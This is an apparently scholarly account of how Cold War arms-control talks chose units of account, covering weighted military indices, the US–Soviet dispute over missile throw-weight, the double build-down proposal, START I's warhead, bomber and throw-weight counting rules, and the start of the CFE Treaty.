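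Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that force employment, meaning the way an army uses its troops and weapons, affects the outcome of battles as much as numbers or technology do. An army that disperses, takes cover and coordinates its movement with its fire can survive modern weapons, while a larger army without these skills may lose its men before it can benefit from its numbers. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) notes that Biddle thought the whole study of war rested on weak empirical foundations. If he is right about force employment, better weights for tanks and guns would improve an index's predictions only to a limited extent, because much of the difference in outcomes comes from how armies fight, which the index does not measure.

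### Why treaties mostly kept to simple counts

An analyst who doubts the weights can try several sets and report the range, but a treaty needs one set that both sides accept. Governments had failed to agree on one for the naval yardstick of 1929, and the weapon scores of the 1970s were no easier to share. Lussier had to rely on an Army report from 1979 because later Pentagon assessments either used other methods or were secret. Showing the Soviet Union those scores would have revealed which Soviet weapons the Americans feared and which American weapons they thought weak.

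Verification was another obstacle. Satellites could not measure a missile's accuracy, and Santa Fe Corporation's figures for Soviet weapons were intelligence estimates, often the midpoint of a range. Because CMP depends on the square of the miss distance (CEP), a small error in CEP produces a larger error in CMP. If analysts put a missile's CEP at 0.25 nautical miles and the true figure is 0.20, its CMP is 56 per cent higher than they calculate.

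A ceiling on a weighted score would also have encouraged each side to make improvements that the formula undervalued. Under Gorman's tank formula, doubling a standard tank's rating for night fighting raises its total score by only 1.8 per cent, so a country could have fitted night sights to all its tanks and given up hardly any of them to stay under the ceiling. Negotiators would have had to reopen the formula each time a weapon improved. Recent proposals to limit AI by effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for the efficiency of its algorithms, have the same problem.

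American officials put a weighted measure into one proposal, the "double build-down" of 1983, but the proposal never became a treaty. Usually, negotiators limited items that both sides could count, and analysts scored the results at home. While the two alliances were negotiating limits on conventional weapons, the Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of a CFE Treaty* (1990) used WEI/WUV scores to assess a draft that limited the numbers of tanks, guns and aircraft.

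## The dispute over missile throw-weight, 1973–1985

Throw-weight appealed to American critics of launcher ceilings because it reflected a missile's size without requiring a panel of experts to decide how much each missile should count. It is the weight of the payload alone (warheads, release stage and decoys). Most of a missile's launch-weight is fuel, so two missiles with the same launch-weight can have different throw-weights if one has better engines. Throw-weight also differs from yield, which depends on a warhead's design as well as its weight.

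A government cannot weigh another country's missile, so analysts estimate its throw-weight from flight tests. A missile under test radios back measurements, known as telemetry, which other countries can also receive. Analysts can use these to work out the missile's acceleration and, if they know the engine's thrust, the mass it is pushing. In an invented example, the last main engine produces 200,000 newtons of thrust and accelerates the missile at 20 metres per second squared just before it stops, ignoring gravity. The mass at that moment is 10,000 kg. If the empty stage weighs 2,400 kg, the throw-weight is 7,600 kg. Overestimating the thrust by 5 per cent would add 500 kg to the result. A country can also encrypt its telemetry, which Rowny recalled as one of the verification problems in SALT II.

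A missile may carry less in a test than it is able to. In early 1983, William Clark sent President Reagan an interagency recommendation on this point (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Clark)*). Existing types of missile would count at the greatest throw-weight shown in any test, and new types under a rule much like the one START I later adopted. With some supporting restrictions, officials expected to monitor Soviet throw-weight with less than 10 per cent uncertainty. But 10 per cent of the Soviet total was about 500,000 kg, equal to the combined throw-weight of 67 of the largest Soviet missiles.

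Throw-weight also limits how many warheads a missile could carry in future. The SS-18, which had flown with ten warheads, could throw 7,600 kg. The RAND study *Key Issues for the Strategic Offensive Force Reduction Portion* (Warner, Kent and DeValk, 1985) allowed 400 kg for each modern warhead, including its share of the release stage. On that basis, an SS-18 could carry nineteen warheads.

### The size of the Soviet lead

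American estimates of the Soviet lead in throw-weight range from about 3:1 to more than 4:1. The table compares a secret briefing, recorded in *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* (Foreign Relations of the United States), with figures from the Congressional Research Service (1982), Lowenthal's *The START Proposal* (1982), *Time* and the RAND study. Figures given in pounds have been converted.

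| Source | Soviet Union, million kg | United States, million kg | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All ballistic missiles* | | | |
| Council briefing, April 1982 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Congressional Research Service, December 1982 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Time, November 1985 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Warner and colleagues, spring 1986 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| *Land-based missiles only* | | | |
| Lowenthal, June 1982 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
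| Warner and colleagues, spring 1986 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

Estimates of the Soviet lead differ mostly because some sources include submarine missiles and others do not. The two countries had nearly equal throw-weight at sea, about 1.0 million kg for the Soviet Union and 0.9 million for the United States, so including it lowers the ratio from 4.5 to just under 3. Rowny gave the lead as 3½ to 1 in one part of his recollections and roughly four times in another. State Department officials added to the confusion by using "250% advantage" to mean two and a half times as much, when it literally means three and a half times as much.

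### The case for counting throw-weight

Schlesinger was an early advocate of counting throw-weight, warning in 1974 about how many warheads existing Soviet missiles could hold. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I and later campaigned against SALT II, also pressed for attention to it, as did Rowny. They reasoned that a country can add warheads to a large missile fairly quickly, but needs new missiles to gain lifting power. Clark's papers of September 1983 apply this reasoning to a treaty that gives both sides equal numbers of warheads. The side with more throw-weight could use larger warheads or, if it broke out of the treaty, deploy more of them.

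According to RAND figures for 1986, the Soviet Union had 9,218 missile warheads, with about 586 kg of throw-weight for each, while the United States had 7,877, with about 241 kg for each. The Soviet missiles could have carried 13,500 warheads at 400 kg each, or more than 22,000 at the American average, though many small submarine warheads, of little use against silos, lowered that average.

Throw-weight also mattered for bombarding large areas. If the United States scattered several hundred warheads on armoured vehicles across 10,000 square miles, an attacker who did not know where the vehicles were would have to bombard the whole area. Warner and colleagues estimated that this would take about 250 SS-18s, or some 2 million kg of throw-weight, if the vehicles could withstand a blast pressure of 30 pounds per square inch. That was more than a third of the Soviet total. A cap on throw-weight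 would therefore have limited how many such areas the Soviet Union could attack at once. Rowny added that larger missiles were more accurate because they had room for better guidance equipment.

### The case against

State Department officials thought throw-weight was losing importance as missiles became more accurate and warheads delivered more yield for their weight. They pointed out that nobody considered the Soviet Union two and a half times as strong as the United States. Throw-weight was also harder to define, count and verify than missiles or warheads.

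The American total was low partly because of American choices. Rowny himself complained that the United States had put so few warheads on its ICBMs. According to Warner and colleagues, the United States had no plans to raise its throw-weight greatly. Equality at a level between the two totals would therefore have required Soviet cuts while permitting American increases that Washington did not intend to make. Equality at the American level, 1.9 million kg each, would have favoured the United States in warhead numbers. At each side's 1986 average throw-weight per warhead, the United States could have had about 7,900 missile warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,200, unless a separate ceiling limited warheads too.

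Throw-weight also left out bombers. Warner and colleagues credited American bombers with 3,280 weapons and Soviet ones with 660, enough to put the United States ahead in total strategic weapons, by 11,157 to 9,878. Supporters of a throw-weight limit could justify treating bombers separately because bombers take hours to arrive, and American ones would have faced about 10,000 Soviet anti-aircraft missile launchers, while the United States had none to defend its own territory. But these differences justified only discounting bombers, and a throw-weight total excluded them entirely.

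The breakout argument was strongest against a treaty that removed warheads but left the missiles in place. If the Soviet Union took five warheads off each SS-18, it would keep the throw-weight needed to put them back, whereas destroying half its SS-18s would eliminate those missiles' throw-weight as well. The strength of the case for adding a throw-weight limit to a warhead ceiling therefore depended on how the parties made their cuts.

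### The American opening of 1982

In April 1982 Richard Burt, a State Department official, gave Reagan and his advisers a list of possible units of account for the new Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START): missile warheads, launchers, throw-weight, the weight of the warheads alone, bombers, and the weapons on bombers. According to figures given at the meeting, the Soviet Union led in deployed missile warheads, 7,500 to 7,100. If each missile was counted as carrying the maximum number of warheads under the SALT rules, the United States led, 9,500 to 8,800.

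All the agencies wanted to cut missile warheads to 4,000 or 5,000 on each side, but they disagreed about what else to limit. The State Department wanted a ceiling of 1,500 launchers and cuts in heavy missiles. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to limit the weight of warheads. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, wanted Soviet throw-weight brought down to the American level. He thought the number of warheads was a poor measure because it ignored their accuracy and yield. When Reagan asked whether warhead numbers would be hard to verify, Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, replied that throw-weight and accuracy would be harder.

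General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also noted that American war plans called for 13,000 to 15,000 strategic weapons, while the country had about 9,000. The proposals would cut missile warheads, but the military planned to add weapons, including many on bombers. A ceiling that covered only missiles would still allow the bomber weapons.

Reagan announced the American position at Eureka College in Illinois on 9 May. In a first phase, each side would reduce to 5,000 warheads on no more than 850 land-based and submarine missiles, with at most 2,500 of the warheads on land-based missiles. The cuts would take five to ten years. A second phase would equalise throw-weight.

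The Congressional Research Service calculated what this would require of each side:

| Limit | American cut | Soviet cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 warheads | 2,452 | 2,400 |
| 850 missiles | 746 | more than 1,400 |
| Throw-weight near the American level | little or none | about 3.2 million kg |

The warhead cuts were almost equal, but they would have affected different parts of the two forces. The United States had 2,152 warheads on land, already below the 2,500 limit, so it could have made its whole cut at sea. The Soviet Union would have had to remove 58 per cent of its land-based warheads. The second phase would have required large further changes from the Soviet Union and almost none from the United States.

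Henry Kissinger objected in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the plan would also make American submarines more vulnerable, because an enemy that learned to find them would have fewer to hunt. With 2,500 to 3,000 warheads at sea, the United States could keep at most fifteen submarines, compared with the 42 it could have under SALT, and no more than ten would be on patrol at once.

### Direct and indirect limits

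Putting off throw-weight to a second phase did not settle the argument in Washington. A direct limit would cap each side's total in kilograms, while an indirect limit would reduce the total by restricting the missiles that contributed most to it. Before the talks opened, Clark told Reagan that the critical unresolved issue was how to treat heavy Soviet missiles. Time's *At the other Geneva arms talks, the U.S. digs in* reported that the United States added a demand that autumn, largely at the Pentagon's urging, for the Soviet Union to cut its SS-18 and SS-19 launchers by two thirds. Each side could keep 210 of these larger missiles, including at most 110 heavy ones like the SS-18. Officials expected the first-phase limits to cut Soviet throw-weight by about half, to 2.5 million kg or less.

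A direct cap would have given the Soviet Union more freedom to choose its mix of missiles than the indirect limit. Its 308 SS-18s alone could throw about 2.3 million kg, more than the whole American missile force could. Under a direct cap of 2.5 million kg, it could have kept all 308 and given up nearly everything else. Under the indirect limit, it would have had to scrap 198 of them whatever it did with its other missiles. But the United States would have had to verify a direct cap from estimates of each missile's throw-weight, while it could have verified the indirect limit by counting silos.

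The agencies debated this in January 1983, in papers that Clark collected for the president. The Pentagon and Rowny, now the chief negotiator, wanted to merge the two phases and immediately propose a direct limit of about 1.8 million kg. They argued that the United States could demand a throw-weight limit in return for the limits the Soviet Union wanted on American cruise missiles. If it postponed throw-weight, it might concede the cruise missile limits first. Openly seeking equal throw-weight would also explain why the Americans were singling out heavy missiles, which might otherwise look like an arbitrary attack on the structure of Soviet forces. And a direct cap could replace the complicated limits of 210 and 110.

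The State Department wanted to keep the phases. A direct limit would require the Soviet Union to give up 65 per cent of its throw-weight while the United States gave up little or nothing, and critics in America and Europe would call that non-negotiable. The public understood missiles and warheads, but few people outside the field understood throw-weight. State also expected the first-phase cuts to make the later goal more realistic. Both camps ultimately wanted equal throw-weight just below the American level but disagreed about when and how to ask for it.

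Reagan kept the two phases. He approved an eventual equal throw-weight ceiling below 1.9 million kg and allowed the delegation to discuss limits on cruise missiles only if the Soviet Union was equally ready to discuss direct limits on throw-weight. That compromise lasted less than six months. In the summer of 1983 the United States proposed a single phase and offered to drop the indirect limits if the Soviet Union preferred a direct limit. American negotiators said that the level was negotiable and that they were not insisting on the American total.

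### The Soviet objections

The Soviet Union rejected both methods. According to Kartchner's *Soviet Policy Toward Strategic Arms Reductions, 1982-1987* (1988), its officials called throw-weight an issue the Americans had invented to label certain Soviet weapons destabilising. They said that accuracy and yield mattered more, and that equal throw-weight would breach the principle of "equality and equal security" because only their side would have to give up much. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, told a West German interviewer that the United States was a sea power and the Soviet Union a land power, and complained that the Americans wanted to cut land-based missiles while leaving sea-based ones aside.

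The two governments also meant different things by "destabilising". The Americans worried most about large silo-based missiles that could strike first and that an enemy could destroy on the ground. Soviet negotiators often applied the word to American submarine and cruise missiles, because these weapons could arrive with little warning.

Soviet negotiators were also wary of warheads as a unit. They preferred to count missiles and bombers, and in July 1983 proposed a combined ceiling of 1,800, with no more than 680 MIRVed land-based missiles. They also suggested limiting how many warheads each MIRVed missile could carry. American officials calculated that the plan would allow the Soviet Union more than 11,000 missile warheads, including 6,800 on MIRVed land-based missiles. Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, denied that Moscow meant to leave warheads unlimited and wrote of a ceiling below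 the existing American number, but the Soviet side gave no figure.

Kartchner thought the Soviet Union preferred to count launchers because this left it room to add warheads, and American calculations support his view. But the Soviet complaint about selective limits also had some merit. The United States wanted a strict ceiling on missile warheads, which the Soviet Union kept mostly on land, but only a loose limit on bomber weapons, in which the United States had a large lead.

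### The Scowcroft Commission

In January 1983 Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, to find a way to base the MX, a new American ICBM with ten warheads. According to *The Politics of Saving the MX*, the commission's report called for 100 MX missiles in existing silos, work on a small missile with one warhead, and arms agreements that limited warheads instead of launchers. Scowcroft wrote in his covering letter that the commission's senior counsellors, including Schlesinger and Kissinger, supported the report.

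The choice of unit was closely tied to the small missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Abiding Realities and Strategic Needs* quotes the report on how hard it was to make large, accurate land-based missiles survivable under agreements that limit launcher numbers. A launcher ceiling encourages putting more warheads on each missile, as it did after 1972, which makes every silo a more valuable target.

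Suppose a treaty allows each side 100 launchers. A side gets 1,000 warheads if it builds ten-warhead missiles and 100 if it builds single-warhead missiles, so few governments would choose the smaller ones. If the treaty instead allows each side 1,000 warheads, a side can put them on 100 large missiles or 1,000 small ones. An enemy that aims two warheads at each silo needs 200 to attack the large missiles but 2,000 to attack the small ones, which is twice its own limit.

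The Eureka plan limited each side to 5,000 warheads but also to 850 missiles, so a side that wanted to deploy all its warheads had to average almost six per missile. In the summer of 1983 the administration relaxed the 850 limit to make room for single-warhead missiles.

### The double build-down

Senators William Cohen, Sam Nunn and Charles Percy wanted to go further. On 9 September 1983 they sent Scowcroft a letter, now in a file released by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (2024), proposing a "double build-down". The first build-down would reduce each side's missile warheads from 8,000 or 9,000 to about 5,000, either by a fixed percentage each year or by retiring old warheads as new ones were added, whichever cut more. The replacement rules would favour small missiles, so a side might have to destroy three warheads for each new one on a MIRVed ICBM. The second build-down would cut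 the total destructive capacity of missiles and bombers by about half.

To measure that capacity, the senators pointed to a method developed by Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general and one of the authors of the RAND study. It gives each weapon a number of "strategic weapon stations". For a MIRVed missile the formula is

S = N or T/400, whichever is larger

where N is the largest number of warheads in the missile's tests (or the number its owner declares, if that is larger) and T is its throw-weight in kilograms. For a single-warhead missile the divisor is 500. A bomber with cruise missiles scores its takeoff weight in pounds divided by 25,000, and one without them scores its takeoff weight divided by 50,000.

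| Weapon | Missile warheads | Throw-weight, kg | Weapon stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 10 | 7,600 | 19 |
| Poseidon | 14 | 1,500 | 14 |
| B-52 bomber with cruise missiles | – | – | about 20 |
| B-52 bomber without them | – | – | about 10 |

A Poseidon missile counts for more than an SS-18 by number of warheads tested, but only a fifth as much by throw-weight. Kent's formula rates the SS-18 about a third higher than the Poseidon. It also rates a B-52 with cruise missiles roughly equal to an SS-18, so each side could trade bombers for missiles on one scale.

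The version in the RAND study combined a ceiling of 5,000 missile warheads with one of 8,500 weapon stations. The Soviet Union's 308 SS-18s would have carried 3,080 warheads but used 5,852 stations. Replacing them with 308 ten-warhead missiles, each with a throw-weight of no more than 4,000 kg, would have reduced that to 3,080 stations. The formula therefore gave the Soviet Union a reason to give up heavy missiles without requiring it to.

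Warner and colleagues estimated that the United States could have had about 1.4 million kg of throw-weight and 275 bombers under these limits. The Soviet Union could have had 3.2 to 3.4 million kg, more than twice as much, but in exchange it would have been limited to 50 heavy bombers, none with cruise missiles.

This was still a weighted index, and the result depended on its constants. Dividing by 500 instead of 400 would have lowered an SS-18 from 19 stations to about 15 and left a Poseidon at 14. Another method that Warner and colleagues describe divides throw-weight by 500 and then adds the number of warheads, which gives 25 for an SS-18 and 17 for a Poseidon. They admitted that many people in Washington found composite measures too complex. Officials also disagreed about what the second build-down should cover. According to a State Department account in Foreign Relations of the United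 States, some took "destructive potential" to mean missile throw-weight, while others included bombers.

The administration preferred a simpler plan for the first build-down. Officials avoided tying cuts to new weapons because they doubted they could verify what counted as "new". Instead, each side would start from 8,800 accountable warheads and remove about 440 a year, 5 per cent of that total, until it reached 5,000. The United States had only about 7,300 warheads deployed, so officials expected to be accused of offering to remove 1,500 that did not exist.

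In October 1983 Reagan endorsed a build-down and brought bombers into the offer, as The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks at the end of the year in a dispute over new American missiles in Europe, before the two sides had agreed on any formula.

New talks began in March 1985. Warner and colleagues thought a ceiling of 5,000 to 6,000 missile warheads could by itself reduce Soviet throw-weight from 5.4 million kg to between 3.2 and 3.8 million kg, provided the treaty also stopped the Soviet Union from making its warheads much heavier. With a ceiling of 7,000 or more, the Soviet Union could keep most of its large missiles. They also concluded that the United States could not expect big Soviet missile cuts unless it accepted real limits on its own bombers.

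That November the United States proposed a limit of 4,500 missile warheads and a direct cut in throw-weight. Time reported that Soviet negotiators had indicated they might accept a written throw-weight limit, though Kartchner found that Moscow kept refusing direct limits through 1987. START I eventually capped throw-weight, along with warheads and launchers.

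## What START I counted, 1985–1991

The talks that began in March 1985 produced START I, which President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It set separate ceilings on missiles and bombers, on warheads, and on throw-weight. The Soviet Union had wanted low totals with freedom to choose the mix of weapons within them, while the United States had wanted extra limits on the large Soviet missiles.

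In autumn 1985 the Soviet side offered deep overall cuts but did not offer to cut any particular weapon, so it could have kept all 308 of its SS-18s. The Americans wanted tighter limits on land-based warheads and a halving of Soviet throw-weight. An internal Soviet analysis, quoted in *Negotiating Primacy*, concluded that the American sublimits would wreck the structure of Soviet forces without affecting the structure of American forces. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, privately told Reagan much the same: "We want to affect their force structure."

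Gorbachev conceded the main point at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. He agreed to halve the SS-18 force to 154 missiles, within totals of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads for each side. He still rejected the other American sublimits.

### A promise or a ceiling

By the Washington summit of December 1987, the Soviet Union had also offered to halve its throw-weight, but its draft put the offer in a "unilateral statement". Nitze questioned this on 9 December in a meeting with Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff. According to the Office of the Historian record, Akhromeyev replied that such a statement would be as binding as the treaty. Ronald Lehman, an American negotiator, explained that Washington also wanted the level the Soviet Union reached after its cut to become a ceiling for both countries.

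Akhromeyev first took this to mean that the United States would halve its throw-weight too, but Lehman said it would not. Akhromeyev then had no objection, and Nitze remarked that a statement binding both sides was no longer unilateral. In their vaguer joint statement, published by the Reagan Library (1987), the leaders said that neither side would exceed the reduced Soviet level and left the negotiators to record this in a "mutually satisfactory" way. The Americans eventually got their ceiling into the treaty text.

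Akhromeyev resisted a sublimit of 3,300 warheads on land-based missiles. He said the Soviet Union would not exceed that number anyway, but saw no reason to accept a limit on land when the Americans refused one at sea. *Soviets Suggest 5,100 Limit on Long-Range Warheads*, in the Los Angeles Times, had reported that the American plan would cut Soviet land-based forces by almost half and leave most of the American submarine force alone. The final treaty did not include the sublimit.

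### The ceilings of 1991

The table compares the ceilings, which the parties had seven years to reach, with each side's holdings in September 1990. The figures come from an official American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

| What the treaty limited | Ceiling | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
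| Accountable warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| – on all ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| – on heavy land-based missiles | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 |
| – on mobile land-based missiles | 1,100 | below ceiling | below ceiling |
| Throw-weight, tonnes | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

The first three ceilings required both countries to make cuts, which were almost equal for total warheads, at 43 per cent for the United States and 42 per cent for the Soviet Union. Only the Soviet Union had to cut heavy missiles and throw-weight, while the United States could have added more than 1,200 tonnes of throw-weight. Neither side had to cut mobile missiles, though the ceiling restricted Soviet plans more than American ones. The United States had first wanted to ban these missiles, and the Soviet Union had proposed allowing 1,600 warheads on them.

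Some of the ceilings overlapped. The treaty also limited heavy missiles to 154 and fixed the SS-18 at ten warheads, so the limit of 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles repeated the missile limit in another unit. The throw-weight ceiling may not have required much more than the warhead ceiling did. The warhead ceiling required the Soviet Union to cut its missile warheads from 9,416 to 4,900. If its throw-weight had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 3,450 tonnes, below the ceiling of 3,600. The throw-weight ceiling would have mattered more if the Soviet Union had kept large missiles with few warheads on each.

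### Warheads by attribution

The State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* for START I defines "warhead" as "a unit of account". The treaty calls the physical object on a missile a re-entry vehicle. This distinction let the negotiators count the SS-11, an old Soviet missile, as one warhead even when it carried three re-entry vehicles, because the three could not go to separate targets.

In 1987 the two sides disagreed about how to determine the number of warheads counted for each missile. The Soviet delegation wanted to use flight tests, as SALT II had done. The Americans wanted to declare a number for each type and let inspectors check it. Under their plan, a Soviet inspector could choose a submarine and one of its tubes, and the Americans would remove the missile and show him how many re-entry vehicles it carried.

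Akhromeyev liked the inspections but worried about what would happen if relations soured. A country that had tested a missile with fourteen warheads and declared ten could quickly add the other four. He asked why a country would test a missile with more warheads than it meant to deploy. Admiral John Howe answered that the United States wanted to remain free to modernise its missiles.

START I counted warheads by declared number for existing missiles and by flight tests for new ones. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1997) lists 1,500 accountable warheads for Minuteman III in September 1990, or three for each of 500 missiles. Counting seven per missile, the number it had carried in a test, would have made the total 3,500.

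For most new missiles, the negotiators added a minimum based on throw-weight, so that a party could not test a large missile with only a few warheads. The number of warheads had to be at least

N = 0.40 × T / m, rounded down

where T is the missile's throw-weight and m is the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kg and re-entry vehicles of 100 kg would therefore count as at least four warheads. Modern missiles devote about half their throw-weight to re-entry vehicles, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40 per cent because some of its designs were less efficient.

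Russia later declared a new submarine missile, the Bulava, under the treaty. *Bulava has six warheads* (2006) reports six warheads and a throw-weight of 1,150 kg, with the throw-weight subject to confirmation in flight tests. The 40 per cent rule would have required a count above six only if the lightest re-entry vehicle had weighed less than about 66 kg.

### The bomber discount

A bomber armed with nuclear bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it carried. Rowny recalled his surprise when Akhromeyev himself suggested such a rule at Reykjavik.

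The two sides took longer to agree on how to count bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The Soviet side wanted to count them at full capacity, which meant 20 or more missiles for an American B-52. The Americans proposed counting six missiles for every bomber, arguing that bombers rarely flew with a full load because crews gave up some weapons to carry fuel and equipment. Akhromeyev replied that American bombers could use foreign bases closer to their targets, so they needed less fuel and could carry more missiles.

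The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to count each of the first 150 American cruise missile bombers as ten warheads, though each could carry up to 20 cruise missiles. Each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight warheads and could carry up to 16 missiles. Any further bomber counted as one warhead for each cruise missile it was equipped to carry.

Figures from Mehuron, in *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal*, show what these rules meant for an American force under START:

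| Aircraft | Number | Weapons carried | Accountable warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-2, with bombs and short-range missiles | 20 | 320 | 20 |
| B-1B, with bombs and short-range missiles | 95 | 1,520 | 95 |
| B-52H, with long-range cruise missiles | 93 | 1,860 | 930 |
| Total | 208 | 3,700 | 1,045 |

Mehuron also lists 4,856 warheads on American missiles. With the bombers' weapons the total is 8,556, but the treaty's rules counted only 5,901, just below the ceiling of 6,000. The bombers carried 43 per cent of the weapons but made up only 18 per cent of the treaty total. If the United States gave up one ten-warhead MX, it could add ten B-1Bs carrying 160 weapons, as long as it stayed within 1,600 missiles and bombers.

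The Americans again argued that bombers were too slow for a surprise attack, and Reagan had told his advisers in April 1982 that they were also easier to spot. That argument supports some discount, but it does not explain why a bomber with sixteen weapons should count as one weapon. The argument was also weaker for the B-2, which the Americans had designed to be hard to detect.

On paper, the cruise missile discount was nearly even. If both sides used it fully, the United States would have 1,500 uncounted cruise missiles and the Soviet Union 1,440. But according to a Soviet analysis, Moscow would deploy only about 1,600 cruise missiles on bombers, roughly half the number the United States planned. By its estimate, the United States could deploy 8,336 actual warheads under the treaty and the Soviet Union 7,380. American officials estimated a wider gap, with 9,500 American warheads to about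 7,000 Soviet ones.

### How the treaty measured throw-weight

START I counted each type of missile at its greatest throw-weight in flight tests, as American officials had recommended in 1983. In most cases throw-weight meant the weight of everything that separated from the last main stage, except burned fuel and the protective cover over the nose. The Soviet Union had insisted on excluding the cover because it was not part of the weapon.

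The measurement began when the missile was still 1,000 metres per second short of its final speed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* explains that this closed a loophole. Otherwise, a country could have put an extra tonne of ballast on a missile and dropped it just before the engine stopped, learning how the missile flew with the heavier load while recording only the lighter one.

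If the last stage released the warheads, its weight and remaining fuel counted too. The Americans had negotiated this rule for one Soviet submarine missile, the SS-N-23. Late in the talks, the Soviet Union announced that none of its missiles, including the SS-N-23, worked this way. The United States let the SS-N-23 count under the ordinary rule but reserved the right to challenge similar designs in future.

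Each country checked the other's figures with its own means of observation, and a separate protocol covered flight-test telemetry. The owner of each new type of missile also had to announce two test flights in advance so that the other side could prepare its equipment. If the countries disagreed about the result, the owner's figure stood until a joint commission resolved the dispute.

The treaty's throw-weight totals for 1990 were nearly a quarter higher for both countries than Warner and colleagues' estimates for 1986, but the ratio of Soviet to US throw-weight was still 2.8 to 1. Changes in the forces may explain some of the increase, and the treaty's definition of throw-weight may explain the rest.

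Throw-weight also helped define a "new type" of missile. A party could not raise the number of warheads attributed to an existing type, so it had a reason to relabel a slightly altered missile as new. To count as new, a missile had to differ from every earlier type in at least one listed respect, such as its number of stages, its fuel or its launch-weight (by at least 10 per cent). A 21 per cent increase in throw-weight also qualified if the length of the first stage had changed by at least 5 per cent.

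Under START I, the throw-weight of an existing missile type could rise by up to 21 per cent, so a missile with 4,000 kg could reach 4,840 kg without becoming a new type. Rowny, in his U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview, recalled that this was the last issue to be settled. The Soviet side had refused to include throw-weight at all until Bush and Gorbachev agreed on the 21 per cent figure over lunch in London in July 1991.

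### Stability or advantage

Both governments said the treaty strengthened "strategic stability", meaning that both sides would have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to expand their forces. The historian James Cameron argues in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) that Washington used this language to cut the weapons in which the Soviet Union was strong. Schelling and his co-author Morton Halperin had wanted forces that could survive an attack, as well as restraint in weapons that could destroy the other side's forces and in defences that could block retaliation. Cameron finds that American officials applied the theory selectively, stressing the SS-18's vulnerability and the threat it posed while playing down the growing accuracy of their own submarine and cruise missiles.

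He compares the two sides' positions in 1985 with the final treaty on five issues. The United States won on heavy missiles, on cruise missiles carried by bombers and on keeping missile defence out of the treaty. It got most of what it wanted on sea-launched cruise missiles. The two sides limited the nuclear ones to 880 each, in separate declarations without verification. The Soviet Union won only on mobile missiles, but they had to stay in small areas most of the time, which made them easier to count but also easier to attack.

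The opposing view, which Secretary of State James Baker presented to the Senate, is that the limits reduced both sides' incentive to strike first. Some Soviet officials partly agreed. Experts in the Soviet Foreign Ministry thought their country had too many warheads in silos that an American attack could destroy. In a crisis, its leaders might have felt pressure to fire those missiles before losing them. Moving warheads to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers would ease that pressure, whatever Washington's motives were.

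The benefit to American silos is less clear. Holmes (1989, *In Nuclear Arms Talks, Go Slow on START*) warned that the United States might cut its own silos faster than the Soviet Union cut the warheads aimed at them, raising the ratio of SS-18 warheads to American silos from about 3 to 1 to 4.2 to 1. In Mehuron's figures, the United States keeps 550 land-based missiles and the ratio falls, but only from 3.1 to 2.8. Rowny also complained that the newest SS-18s were so accurate that half the force could do the work of the whole original one. By the formula for counter-military potential, reducing the miss distance by 29 per cent would offset halving the number of warheads.

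Cameron's account of the bargaining is persuasive, especially since Crowe admitted the aim in private. But a one-sided cut can make both countries safer if it removes weapons that their owner would be tempted to fire early. The treaty probably did this with Soviet weapons. It did much less to reduce the American threat to Soviet silos, because it let the United States keep making its submarine missiles more accurate.

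Gorbachev knew he had conceded more than the Americans. He thought small advantages meant little when either country could destroy the other, and he wanted relief from the cost of the arms race. In May 1987 he told the Politburo that if they started counting "they have a rifle, we have a rifle", they could forget about building socialism.

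## Tanks, guns and aircraft in the CFE Treaty, 1989–2023

NATO and the Warsaw Pact began new talks in Vienna on 9 March 1989, this time about equipment. The talks produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990. It covered land-based weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals.

Critics such as the Heritage Foundation had complained that the earlier talks took "manpower as the unit of account", although they considered tanks and aircraft more destabilising. The new talks had a mandate to prevent surprise attack, and an army cannot overrun a neighbour quickly without armour and artillery. Equipment was also easier to count. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, American negotiators expected equipment to be hard to count, but thought that counting people could become impossible while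 armies were reorganising. The parties limited soldiers in a separate agreement of July 1992, which was only politically binding.

Soviet policy had changed too. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Gorbachev conceded in 1986 and 1987 that NATO might reasonably see the larger Soviet forces as a threat, and that the side with more should make the larger cuts. He also accepted inspections on Soviet territory. These changes would have made a treaty on soldiers easier to reach as well, so the choice of unit only partly explains the agreement.

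### Five ceilings

The treaty gave each alliance the same five ceilings and capped what any one country could hold. The Federation of American Scientists sets these limits beside the holdings that the parties declared at signature:

| | Limit for each alliance | Limit for one country | NATO, 1990 | Warsaw Pact, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
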